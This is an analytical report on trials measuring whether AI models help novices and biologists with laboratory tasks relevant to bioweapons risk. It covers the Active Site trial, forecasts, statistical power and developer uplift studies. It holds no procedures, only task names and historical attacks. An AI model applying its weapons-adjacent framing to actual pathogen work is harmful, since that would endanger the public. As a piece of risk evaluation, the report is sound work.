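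It is harder to judge whether the task was representative. Like most laboratory biology, it required careful handling of living cells and unfamiliar equipment. But the participants worked only with bacteria, while much of the concern about AI and biology involves viruses. OpenAI had originally listed cell culture as another possible task. The participants also received the genetic material, the equipment and a place to work. Success would show that a novice could learn some basic techniques in three days, but not that they could complete a longer and more difficult project.

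Dividing the task into segments worked better. Across both attempts, participants failed a day nine times, eight of them on the second day. Everyone who reached the third day passed it. With only a single overall result, researchers would not have seen that the second day is where to watch most closely and where a model has the most room to help.

The segments were still large, so a failed day doesn't show which step went wrong. The team recommends that future studies also record the number and type of mistakes in each segment. Because the days came in sequence, people who failed early also couldn't attempt the later segments. Researchers could avoid this by giving everyone a good sample at the start of each segment.

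The pilot did well on objectivity because its main measures were bacterial growth and mass spectrometry. Two people, one in each group, passed the daily checks on all three days, but mass spectrometry did not confirm that their bacteria had made proinsulin. Using those checks alone, the team would have counted both as successes.

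## What did the largest laboratory trial find, and why did it fall short of benchmark scores?

In the largest laboratory trial of AI uplift in biology to date, 153 novices spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, about half of them with access to the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four people with models and five without completed the three most important tasks. The group with models did slightly to moderately better on most individual tasks, so a modest benefit is more likely than not. Any benefit was much smaller than the written tests had suggested and most experts had predicted. Researchers who later read the participants' conversations with the models think wrong advice accounts for part of the shortfall.

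### How the trial worked

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to a control group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They were beginners at laboratory work, but many already knew some biology.

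The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing human cells, molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA), producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Growing cells, cloning and producing the virus were the core tasks, because someone who fails at any of them can't make a virus from a genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked and read online forums but couldn't ask anyone for help, whereas in the Los Alamos pilot an expert had helped anyone who got stuck.

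The team took unusual care to prevent bias. It registered the main outcome publicly before participants started, so it could not pick a more favorable one later. Two coordinators collected both groups' samples and intermixed them, so the scientists who scored them did not know who had used a model. After the trial ended, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because it had given participants too little material to reach the original one. It did so before it knew who was in which group.

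### The results

Hong and colleagues report these success rates. For the main outcome, they counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures unless they had already succeeded.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |
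| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |

The main outcome carries the most weight because the team chose it in advance, but only nine people achieved it, four in the model group and five in the control group. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. For that lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed.

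The lack of a significant difference is therefore compatible with a wide range of effects, including none. The confidence interval extends from a reduction of three quarters in the success rate to more than a doubling. The result does count against a very large effect. If models had enabled a quarter of novices to complete the core tasks, a group of 77 would almost never produce only four successes.

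The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. Half the group with models had succeeded by about day 31, compared with about day 45 for the control group. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded and 63% of those without, a difference that does meet the 5% threshold for significance. But having a model may affect who gives up, so the comparison of everyone who started is safer. The team also tested each task separately without correcting for the number of tests, which raises the chance that one looks significant by luck.

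The main outcome leaned towards the control group because of cloning. In the model group, 14 people produced the virus, but only four of them also finished cloning. In the control group, nine people produced it and five of them finished cloning. Slightly better cloning results in the model group would have made the main outcome favour the models.

Because few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a range of plausible effects and updates it using the data. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range if the analysis's assumptions hold. For a task that 20% of people complete without a model, 1.42 would mean about 28% complete it with one, and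 the interval would run from 15% to 52%. They put the probability that models help at all at about 85%.

The pooled estimate is the best single estimate of the models' effect, but it deserves less trust than a planned result because the team decided on the analysis after seeing the data. It also depends on treating the tasks as related, so that success at pipetting is evidence about the effect on cloning. Three other versions of the analysis gave similar estimates.

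People with models also tended to get further through each task. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and every step except the last one in cloning was completed by a larger share of the model group than of the group without models. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps.) This tally overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts towards all the earlier ones. A separate analysis of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task. Models may well help novices get started even if they rarely help them finish within eight weeks.

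### What experts had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many novices would complete the core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts, which the table shows alongside the success rates the trial team assumed when planning the study.

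| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 19% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters were clearly too optimistic about how many people with models would succeed. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the 27% forecast and the 5% result. It is less clear that they were wrong about the relative benefit. The overall median forecasts imply a risk ratio of about 2.3, which is within the trial's wide interval. The virologists' medians imply about 1.3, close to the pooled estimate, although their forecasts of the success rates themselves were the least accurate of any group. The subgroups were small, so comparisons between them are rough.

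The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about an imagined future trial in which 25% of people with models succeed and 5% of those without. For that scenario, the median estimate was 0.7%. The forecasters therefore treated a laboratory trial as relevant to the risk, but even a fivefold uplift would only have roughly doubled their estimate.

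### Was practical skill the barrier?

The most familiar explanation for why the trial's results fell short of benchmark scores is tacit knowledge. The essay *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under the supervision of someone experienced.

Some of what participants reported fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may be better than text for teaching sterile technique or showing what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without models increasingly believed that one would have helped.

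The success rates fit this explanation less well. Cell culture depends heavily on sterile technique and visual judgment, yet more than half the control arm managed it without a teacher. Hong and colleagues describe this as much higher than they had anticipated, although they had planned for 53%, almost exactly the actual rate. Their estimates for the other two core tasks were much too high. They had expected about 59% of the control arm to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. Cloning includes a good deal of computer work, where a language model ought to be most useful.

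*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without. Learning to run a whole procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience would offer little protection.

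The trial gives them some support, since half the control arm reached the required pipetting accuracy in about three days with no teacher. Other parts of their case are weaker. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, an international engineering biology competition. But students usually learn from instructors and colleagues, and the worry is about people who have neither. Experienced scientists may also underestimate how hard their work is for a beginner. The virologists in the forecasting survey expected 30% of novices with only the internet to complete the core tasks, more than four times the actual rate.

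The disagreement is partly about which skills an attacker would need. The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, which took five years to reach production, falls at the hard end of Jia and colleagues' scale. Both sides can agree that such work is difficult and still disagree about whether a small group would have to do it. The trial can't settle that question, because participants worked in a stocked laboratory, did a simplified version of cloning, and never had to combine their separate tasks into one project.

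### Wrong advice

In the trial, Hong and colleagues found that models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. Participants with access to models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, a co-author, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

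Researchers from SecureBio and RAND then examined how much those mistakes mattered. They reconstructed participants' timelines and read their laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The team concentrated on the part of the cloning task where participants chose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, before doing anything by hand. Participants could make these choices entirely at a computer, and the notebooks show what each person chose.

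According to the original records, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and the trial counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to complete the task. Most of the failures therefore appeared to happen at the bench rather than when requesting materials, as the tacit-knowledge explanation would predict.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues counted again, using what each person put into their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

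After the recount, more of the failures seem to come from faulty plans rather than poor lab work. In the original figures, 12 of the 56 people who had the right materials succeeded (21%). In the new figures, 12 of 29 did (41%). Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed, 31 were following a plan that was bound to fail however well they carried it out.

Those 31 might have failed at the bench even with a better plan, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in general, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for everyone else. These counts cover only people who had models, so they can't show whether the models led people to choose worse than they would have with a search engine. Since the two groups finished cloning at nearly the same rate, the safest reading is that the models gave little net help with a choice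 where they should have been most useful.

The recount also weakens one piece of evidence in the models' favour. Requesting the correct materials was one of the steps on which the model group did better, and the trial's original count for that step was too generous. If it was equally generous to both groups, the comparison may still hold, but participants counted as reaching the step had not necessarily understood it.

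Wrong advice explains the results in cloning better than those in virus production, where participants received the DNA they needed and still mostly failed. It is also hard to reconcile with the models' high benchmark scores. Part of the reason for the gap is that a benchmark question gives the model all the relevant information in an expert's words, while a novice has to decide what to tell it.

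### What novices asked

Participants with access to models used them regularly, sending an average of 23 messages a day. But 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to ask good follow-up questions or notice when an answer is incomplete, and that four hours of training may have been too little.

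Neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. This is weak evidence against poor questioning as the main problem, since in that case the heaviest users might have been expected to do best. It is weak because people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide any benefit, and because the amount of use doesn't measure its quality. A person can send many messages and still leave out an important detail.

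Rodriguez and colleagues found that the quality of the questions mattered. The mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models did. Wrong advice is therefore partly a result of poor questioning. A model that answers a full and precise question correctly may answer a vague one wrongly when it should have asked for more information.

A medical trial that involved no laboratory work found a similar gap. Bean and colleagues, writing in *Nature Medicine*, gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some people used a language model, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and were no better than the control group at this or at choosing the right level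 of care.

Nobody in that trial had to handle cells or equipment, so a lack of manual skill can't explain the result. The difficulty was in the conversation between person and model. This makes it more plausible that the same difficulty held back the laboratory novices, though it doesn't show how much. A medical scenario also gives a person only one short conversation, while the laboratory participants had eight weeks to learn from their mistakes.

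Luca Righetti, another of the trial's authors, thinks the result suggests that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. In an essay for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, he cautions that the help available in the real world may grow after the trial ends if users improve with practice or other companies build better tools around the same model.

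### Too little time

The participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, and the rules barred them from studying the tasks at home. They also had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Half the control arm had not succeeded at cell culture by day 45 of the 57-day trial, which left them less than two weeks for virus production, if they reached it at all. A longer trial would very probably have raised the success rates in both arms.

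It is harder to say whether more time would have increased uplift. The model group reached the halfway mark in cell culture about two weeks earlier, and with more time that lead might have produced more finished projects, or the control arm might have caught up, as seemed to happen in the Los Alamos pilot when people got a second attempt. Some people spent their last attempt at cloning on the wrong pieces of DNA, which time pressure can't explain unless more time would have led them to discover the mistake. Some of them might have discovered it, because they could send their products for sequencing and have results within a day.

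### Would newer models do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and suggest that future trials could find greater uplift. Their finding is good evidence that the models' advice has improved, and it makes the 2025 result a poor guide to what current models can do for a novice. However, the reanalysis compared only the models' answers, so it did not measure whether the better advice improves novices' laboratory work.

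The trial's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much the model group might have gained from better advice on cloning. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished cloning instead of 12. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the control arm. This estimate is probably optimistic, for the reasons above. Even then, only 14 people in the model group produced the virus, so at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks unless the models had also helped more with virus production. That would still have been nearly three times the control arm's rate.

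The newest models still do poorly on harder cloning problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the top score, 30.6%, on *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can design complete cloning experiments. When the task was to develop a full protocol, the model passed 27% of the time, and it failed 14 of the 50 problems in all ten attempts. It rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge. More often, its design left out something essential, such as a control to show whether the experiment had worked.

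This is compatible with the improvement Rodriguez and colleagues describe, because participants in the trial chose from a short list of materials, which is much easier than designing an experiment from scratch. But the ten-attempt figure points to a problem for novices, who may not recognise the one good design among several bad ones. *BenchBench-Cloning* warns that current systems are convincing enough to mislead the people most likely to rely on them.

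Only another trial can show whether these improvements outweigh the remaining errors in laboratory work. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the results of the same trial with 2026 models. The median forecast was that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% if the trial were repeated in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before anyone had reported how many of the 2025 participants were working from a plan that could not succeed.

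## How large must a laboratory trial be, and can close observation replace statistics?

In Active Site's trial, about 6% of the control arm completed the core tasks. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 355 people in each arm, and the trial had about 76. A trial of that size can usually detect a jump to around 21% but will usually miss a doubling. The Los Alamos scientists think researchers should worry less about such numbers and watch more closely what participants do. Close observation can reveal how a model helps or misleads people, often with only a handful of participants, but it can't show how much difference the model makes.

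### The case against hypothesis testing

Romero-Severson and colleagues write that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a single test to settle whether uplift occurred. They add that regulators don't currently need an unambiguous yes or no. The researchers would rather have a detailed record of the mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the model.

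Active Site, by contrast, fixed its main outcome and its analysis code before the analysts knew who had used a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* explains that researchers make many choices about prompts, data processing and analysis, and that without a plan fixed in advance they can, even unintentionally, choose the ones that produce a striking result.

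A control arm helps observers avoid crediting or blaming models for results that novices would have reached without them. In Active Site's trial, 69% of the novices with models succeeded at growing human cells, as did 55% of the control arm. An observer who watched only the first group might have credited the models with its success. The two groups finished cloning at nearly the same rate, although the models gave some wrong DNA sequences, which might have led the same observer to conclude that they hindered the novices.

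A trial can still test AI uplift when participants differ in talent and motivation, because random assignment spreads those differences across both groups by chance. A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. With ten people the interval is too wide to be much use, so a larger study is needed.

The Los Alamos argument is stronger on differences between settings. A precise result for Boston undergraduates using mid-2025 models may not apply to other people or later models, however many undergraduates take part. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running such trials, including rapid changes in models and in people's skills in using them. One solution the paper describes is a library of standard tasks, which would make trials of different models easier to compare.

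The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The Los Alamos pilot had a randomised control arm, and the team behind it wants larger studies, possibly run by a consortium, and accepts that measuring the size of uplift would take more participants. Luca Righetti, who favours regular randomised trials, writes in an essay for METR that policymakers should still look at all the available evidence.

### How many people a trial needs

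Statistical power is the chance that a study of a given size detects an effect that is really there. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, meaning that the test looks for a change in either direction and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. The number of people needed in each arm is then approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

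where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 6% to 12%, the formula gives about 353 people per arm. For a rise from 6% to 21%, it gives about 78. A slightly more accurate version gives 355 and 80. The difference between the success rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people.

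The table applies the more accurate version to several cases, with results rounded to the nearest five. The last column uses the stricter 0.5% level that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for novel claims about AI's effects.

| Scenario | Without model | With model | People per arm, 5% level | People per arm, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doubling | 6% | 12% | 355 | 605 |
| A gain of 15 points | 6% | 21% | 80 | 135 |
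| The forecasters' medians | 12% | 27% | 110 | 185 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 70 | 115 |

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power and a one-sided test. Such a test can detect only improvement, so a harmful effect can't count as a finding, but it needs fewer people than a two-sided test (about 280 per arm for the doubling, at 80% power). On the team's assumptions, the trial required about 75 people per arm. If the forecasters had been exactly right, it would have required about 115 per arm with the same test and power, so it would still have been somewhat too small.

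The low success rates made the problem much worse. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the control arm's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, was 73%.

Power is useful for planning a trial, but once the data are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to what the trial has ruled out. For the main outcome, the interval runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. This excludes the 15-point gain implied by the forecasters' medians and the 21.6-point gain that Active Site planned for, but not a doubling, which would be a gain of 6.6 points.

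Whether 76 people per arm is enough therefore depends on the smallest effect that would change someone's decision. Righetti says that having a baseline makes the implications of a future result, such as a 15-point gain, clearer. About 80 people per arm would usually detect a gain of that size. If a government would act on a doubling from 6% to 12%, it needs a trial of about 710 people in total. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million for 153 participants. At the same cost per person, the larger trial would cost almost $9 million, though the figure would be lower if, as Righetti says, most of the costs are fixed.

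The Los Alamos pilot would have needed fewer people because the gap between its groups was so large. If its first-attempt success rates of 20% and 60% were the true rates, about 23 people per group would have been enough. But rates from groups of five are very unreliable, and a follow-up with 23 per group would probably have too few people if the true gap is smaller.

The Los Alamos advice to choose a task that very few people complete without the model works well for detecting a gain of a fixed number of percentage points. By the formula, detecting a 15-point gain takes 80 people per arm from a starting rate of 6%, but about 170 from a starting rate of 40%. A very hard task is a poor choice for detecting a doubling, because doubling a very low completion rate adds only a few points, and so small a gain is hard to detect.

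### The Los Alamos sample-size rule

As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making the group with the model about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, the group should have at least 100 people. They reason that researchers want to detect successful uplift that happens about 1% of the time.

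An attacker's chance of giving up is different from a model's chance of producing a success. Someone with a 1% chance of quitting after each failure would make 100 attempts on average if none succeeded. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, that person would have about an even chance of succeeding before quitting. Rare successes therefore matter more when attackers are persistent. Even so, 100 people trying once each are not equivalent to one person trying 100 times, because a person can learn from failure. Basing a trial's size on the chance of giving up also makes the trial too small when attackers are less determined, since a 50% chance would call for a group of only two.

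A trial of 100 people is too small to reliably detect an event that has a 1% chance of happening to each participant. The chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Raising that to 95% takes about 300 people. If nobody in a group of 100 succeeded, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

A single success wouldn't show that the model caused it, either, and the rule doesn't give a size for the control arm. If 1% of people with the model succeed and nobody without it does, a trial would need about 800 people per arm to reliably show that the difference isn't due to chance.

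### Getting more from the same participants

Researchers can also learn more from each participant, for example by dividing a task into segments. Active Site points out that when only about 6% of people finish everything, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Single tasks and steps produce more successes to compare.

How much this helps depends on which segments the model improves. Suppose a project has three segments, and 40% of the control arm pass each one independently, so that 6.4% pass all three. If a model doubles the pass rate on one segment to 80%, fewer than 25 people per arm are enough to detect the change there. If the model instead doubles the overall success rate by improving all three segments equally, each pass rate rises only from 40% to about 50%. Detecting that change on any one segment takes about 360 people per arm, no fewer than a trial measuring only overall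 success would need.

Averaging each person's results over the three segments would cut the number of participants needed to about 120, if success on one segment were unrelated to success on another. But the same people tend to do well on several tasks. In Active Site's control arm, 14 people finished cloning and nine produced the virus. Five people did both, whereas one or two would be expected if the tasks were unrelated. With the correlation of 0.4 that Hong and colleagues assumed between two of their tasks, about 215 participants would be needed. The average also measures help with a typical segment rather than success at the whole project.

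Segments must be independent for a fair comparison. On the second day of the Los Alamos pilot, three of five people with the model passed on the first attempt, compared with one of four in the control group, which was smaller because one person had already failed. If a model helps weaker participants pass the first segment, they may then fail the second and make the model look less useful there. This is another reason to give everyone a good sample at the start of each segment.

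Trials use intermediate milestones to credit partial progress, on the assumption that a participant who reaches one is closer to success. Active Site's milestone for virus production didn't fit that assumption well. It required more than 25% of a participant's cells to glow, a sign that the cells had taken up the DNA. Ten people with models reached the milestone, but 14 later met the standard for producing the virus.

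The choice of milestone also affected the comparison. The groups were almost identical on the 25% milestone, which the team chose in advance, at 13.0% with models and 13.2% without. Hong and colleagues later divided the task into finer steps and used a 5% threshold instead, and the model group was ahead on every step of virus production. The lower threshold may well be the better measure, since the original one was harder to reach than the final goal, but the comparison chosen in advance deserves more weight.

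Hong and colleagues analysed the finer steps with a model that assumes AI access multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same factor. That assumption is doubtful for cloning, where the group with AI was ahead at every step except the last.

Recording when people succeed, as well as whether they do, can provide more information without changing the task. In cell culture, comparing success rates gave a one-sided p-value of 0.059, while comparing how quickly people succeeded gave 0.012. Over 53 days, people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. This method assumes that people who dropped out would otherwise have progressed like those who stayed. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so an earlier success could partly reflect how they divided their time. Hong and colleagues therefore treat time to success as a measure of overall efficiency rather than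 of speed at one task.

Researchers can also pool results from several tasks. The pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues treats the tasks as related, which moves uncertain estimates towards the average. For the main outcome, completing all three core tasks, the raw risk ratio was 0.79, but the pooled estimate was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Most of the apparent benefit therefore comes from other information, such as the higher success rates in cell culture and virus production. A version of the model without the shared effect fitted the data almost as well, so the trial gives little reason to prefer one assumption over the other.

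### Several AI models in one trial

Righetti says that adding another AI model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. Active Site gave one group access to models from three companies. This design measures the help available to someone who can choose among the models, but it can't show which model provided that help.

Researchers could test several models in one trial by giving each model its own group and sharing one control group that uses only the internet. With 80 people per group, testing two models would take 240 people instead of the 320 needed for two separate trials. This is enough to compare each model with the internet alone, but usually too few to compare two similar models with each other. Each added comparison also raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real.

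Righetti also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as developers release new models. Researchers would need to recruit new control participants too to keep the comparison fair, because the internet and people's skills change over time.

A control arm without AI may become harder to maintain. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post about software work, quotes METR's finding that 30% to 50% of developers in a study were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The post proposes comparing people who use the current generation of models with people who use the next. In biology, that design would show whether a new model helps more than the old one, but not how much either helps compared with the internet alone, and a threshold for novice uplift depends on that comparison.

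### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

All these methods give researchers more results to choose from. If a model has no effect and a team runs five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The chance grows if the team also tries different definitions of success or leaves out different participants.

Changing a trial's planned analysis is a problem mainly when the team could have known which choice would favour a particular result. Hong and colleagues changed their main statistical test after registering the trial, because so few people had succeeded that the original test was unsuitable. They did so before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new test because it favoured the models. The pooled analysis came later and had no such protection, so the next trial should test its estimate.

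Active Site's public summary does not make this difference clear. After the main result, it gives a "best estimate" that uplift lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times, which matches the interval from the later pooled analysis. The planned analysis gave a wider interval, 0.24 to 2.62. Someone who read only the summary would think the trial had ruled out a large harmful effect more firmly than the planned test did.

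Independent reanalysis is another safeguard. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large study in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original paper, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. Active Site has published its analysis code, so others can more easily check how much the estimate depends on the team's choices.

### Measuring an effect and explaining it

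Close observation needs far fewer people when the aim is to discover a common problem. If a problem affects one user in five, watching five people gives a 67% chance of seeing it at least once, and watching ten gives 89%. This is why the Los Alamos team could learn so much about confusing instructions from a study too small to measure uplift. Unlike a risk ratio, close observation also helps developers find places where safeguards might work, such as a model's instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

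Researchers need a large enough randomised comparison to learn how many more people succeed because of a model, or whether a safeguard reduces that number. They can collect detailed observations in the same trial. Active Site kept participants' notebooks and conversations, which allowed the later review of faulty cloning plans, but that review counted errors only in the group with models. A future team could remove any mention of AI from both groups' notebooks, so that scorers don't know which group they are reading, and then score them all with the same list of errors.

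## Is it enough to test novices?

If novices with a model complete a worrying task, people with more training presumably could too. But if the novices fail, as most did in Active Site's trial, a graduate student with the same model might still succeed, so the result offers little reassurance about anyone else. Developers have tested trained biologists, but only on written plans.

### Why researchers start with novices

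Most people are novices, so a model that made novices dangerous would add far more potential attackers than one that helped only specialists. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass deaths with a pathogen if they could. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs.

Novices are also easier to study. Active Site only had to set a limit on prior laboratory experience, and random assignment then produced two broadly similar groups. The tasks used established techniques, so the team knew in advance what success looked like and could choose harmless materials. A clear success would also be easy to interpret, because it would mean a model had given untrained people an ability they lacked.

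### Why the warning may come late

Critics of the focus on novices argue that trained people will reach a dangerous level first, because they know what to ask, can spot many wrong answers, and already have the manual skills. A government that waits for novices to succeed may therefore learn about the danger long after a model has started helping people who were already nearly capable.

Whether this is right depends partly on how hard the project is. Suppose it has ten steps that must all succeed. A novice has a 50% chance of success at each step and a trained biologist has an 85% chance, and using a model reduces both groups' failure rates at each step by a fifth. The novice's chance of finishing rises from about 0.1% to 0.6%, and the biologist's from about 20% to 28%. The risk ratio is about 6 for novices and only 1.4 for biologists. But in 1,000 attempts by each group, the model adds about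 five successes among the novices and about 80 among the biologists.

The comparison also depends on the number of potential attackers in each group. With 300 novices and 0.2 biologists willing to attack, novices would account for about 90 times as many of the extra successes as biologists. If the project had 30 steps instead of ten, the novices' chances would be so close to zero that biologists would account for about 40 times as many as novices. Whom to test therefore depends largely on how much skill an attack requires, which is the question on which Jia and colleagues disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

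The invented example also assumes that the wish to attack is equally rare in both groups. Two past cases cast some doubt on that. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had graduate-trained scientists in its biological programme, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior biodefence researcher. However, these cases come from a time when hardly anyone without training could have made a serious attempt, so they can't show who would try if a model removed that barrier. Aum's biological attacks failed, which suggests that graduate training was not enough to carry one out successfully.

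CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". This shows that a developer already treats some trained users as a concern, although the quoted wording doesn't establish that any of them wanted a weapon.

Another reply to the critics is that experts have less to gain, because they already know much of what a model could tell them. The evidence on this is mixed. When Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, several independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may be worse at noticing errors outside their own field. In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, by contrast, access to the model raised the accuracy scores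 of biologists with doctorates by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and those of students by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant.

Many people fall between the two groups. At the graduation rate Jia and colleagues cite, the United States alone would produce nearly four million biology graduates over three decades. Someone with a degree and a year in a laboratory may lack only a few specific pieces of knowledge, which a model could supply. A trial limited to novices can't measure how much a model would help such people.

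### What developers have tested

Few developers have published trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

Anthropic has since published several trials of biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence. The biologists had to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Nobody carried out the protocols. Graders scored them against a checklist that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

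In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that biologists with the model scored an average of 0.668 out of a possible 1. This was 1.97 times the average for those with only the internet, which implies that the internet group averaged about 0.34. Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of growing capability. The ratio fell just short of 2, and the average number of critical failures was not below 4.5. But with only 10 people using the model and 11 without it, the trial can't distinguish a true ratio of 1.97 from one slightly above 2.

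The later card for Mythos Preview gives sample sizes and compares several models. Every participant had 16 hours to work, spread over three or four days.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone with software tools | 5 runs | 4.0 |

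The figure for Opus 4.5 differs slightly from the 5.8 in that model's own system card. Biologists did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had three days instead of four or by chance. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than a control group with only the internet, but the control group had just six people.

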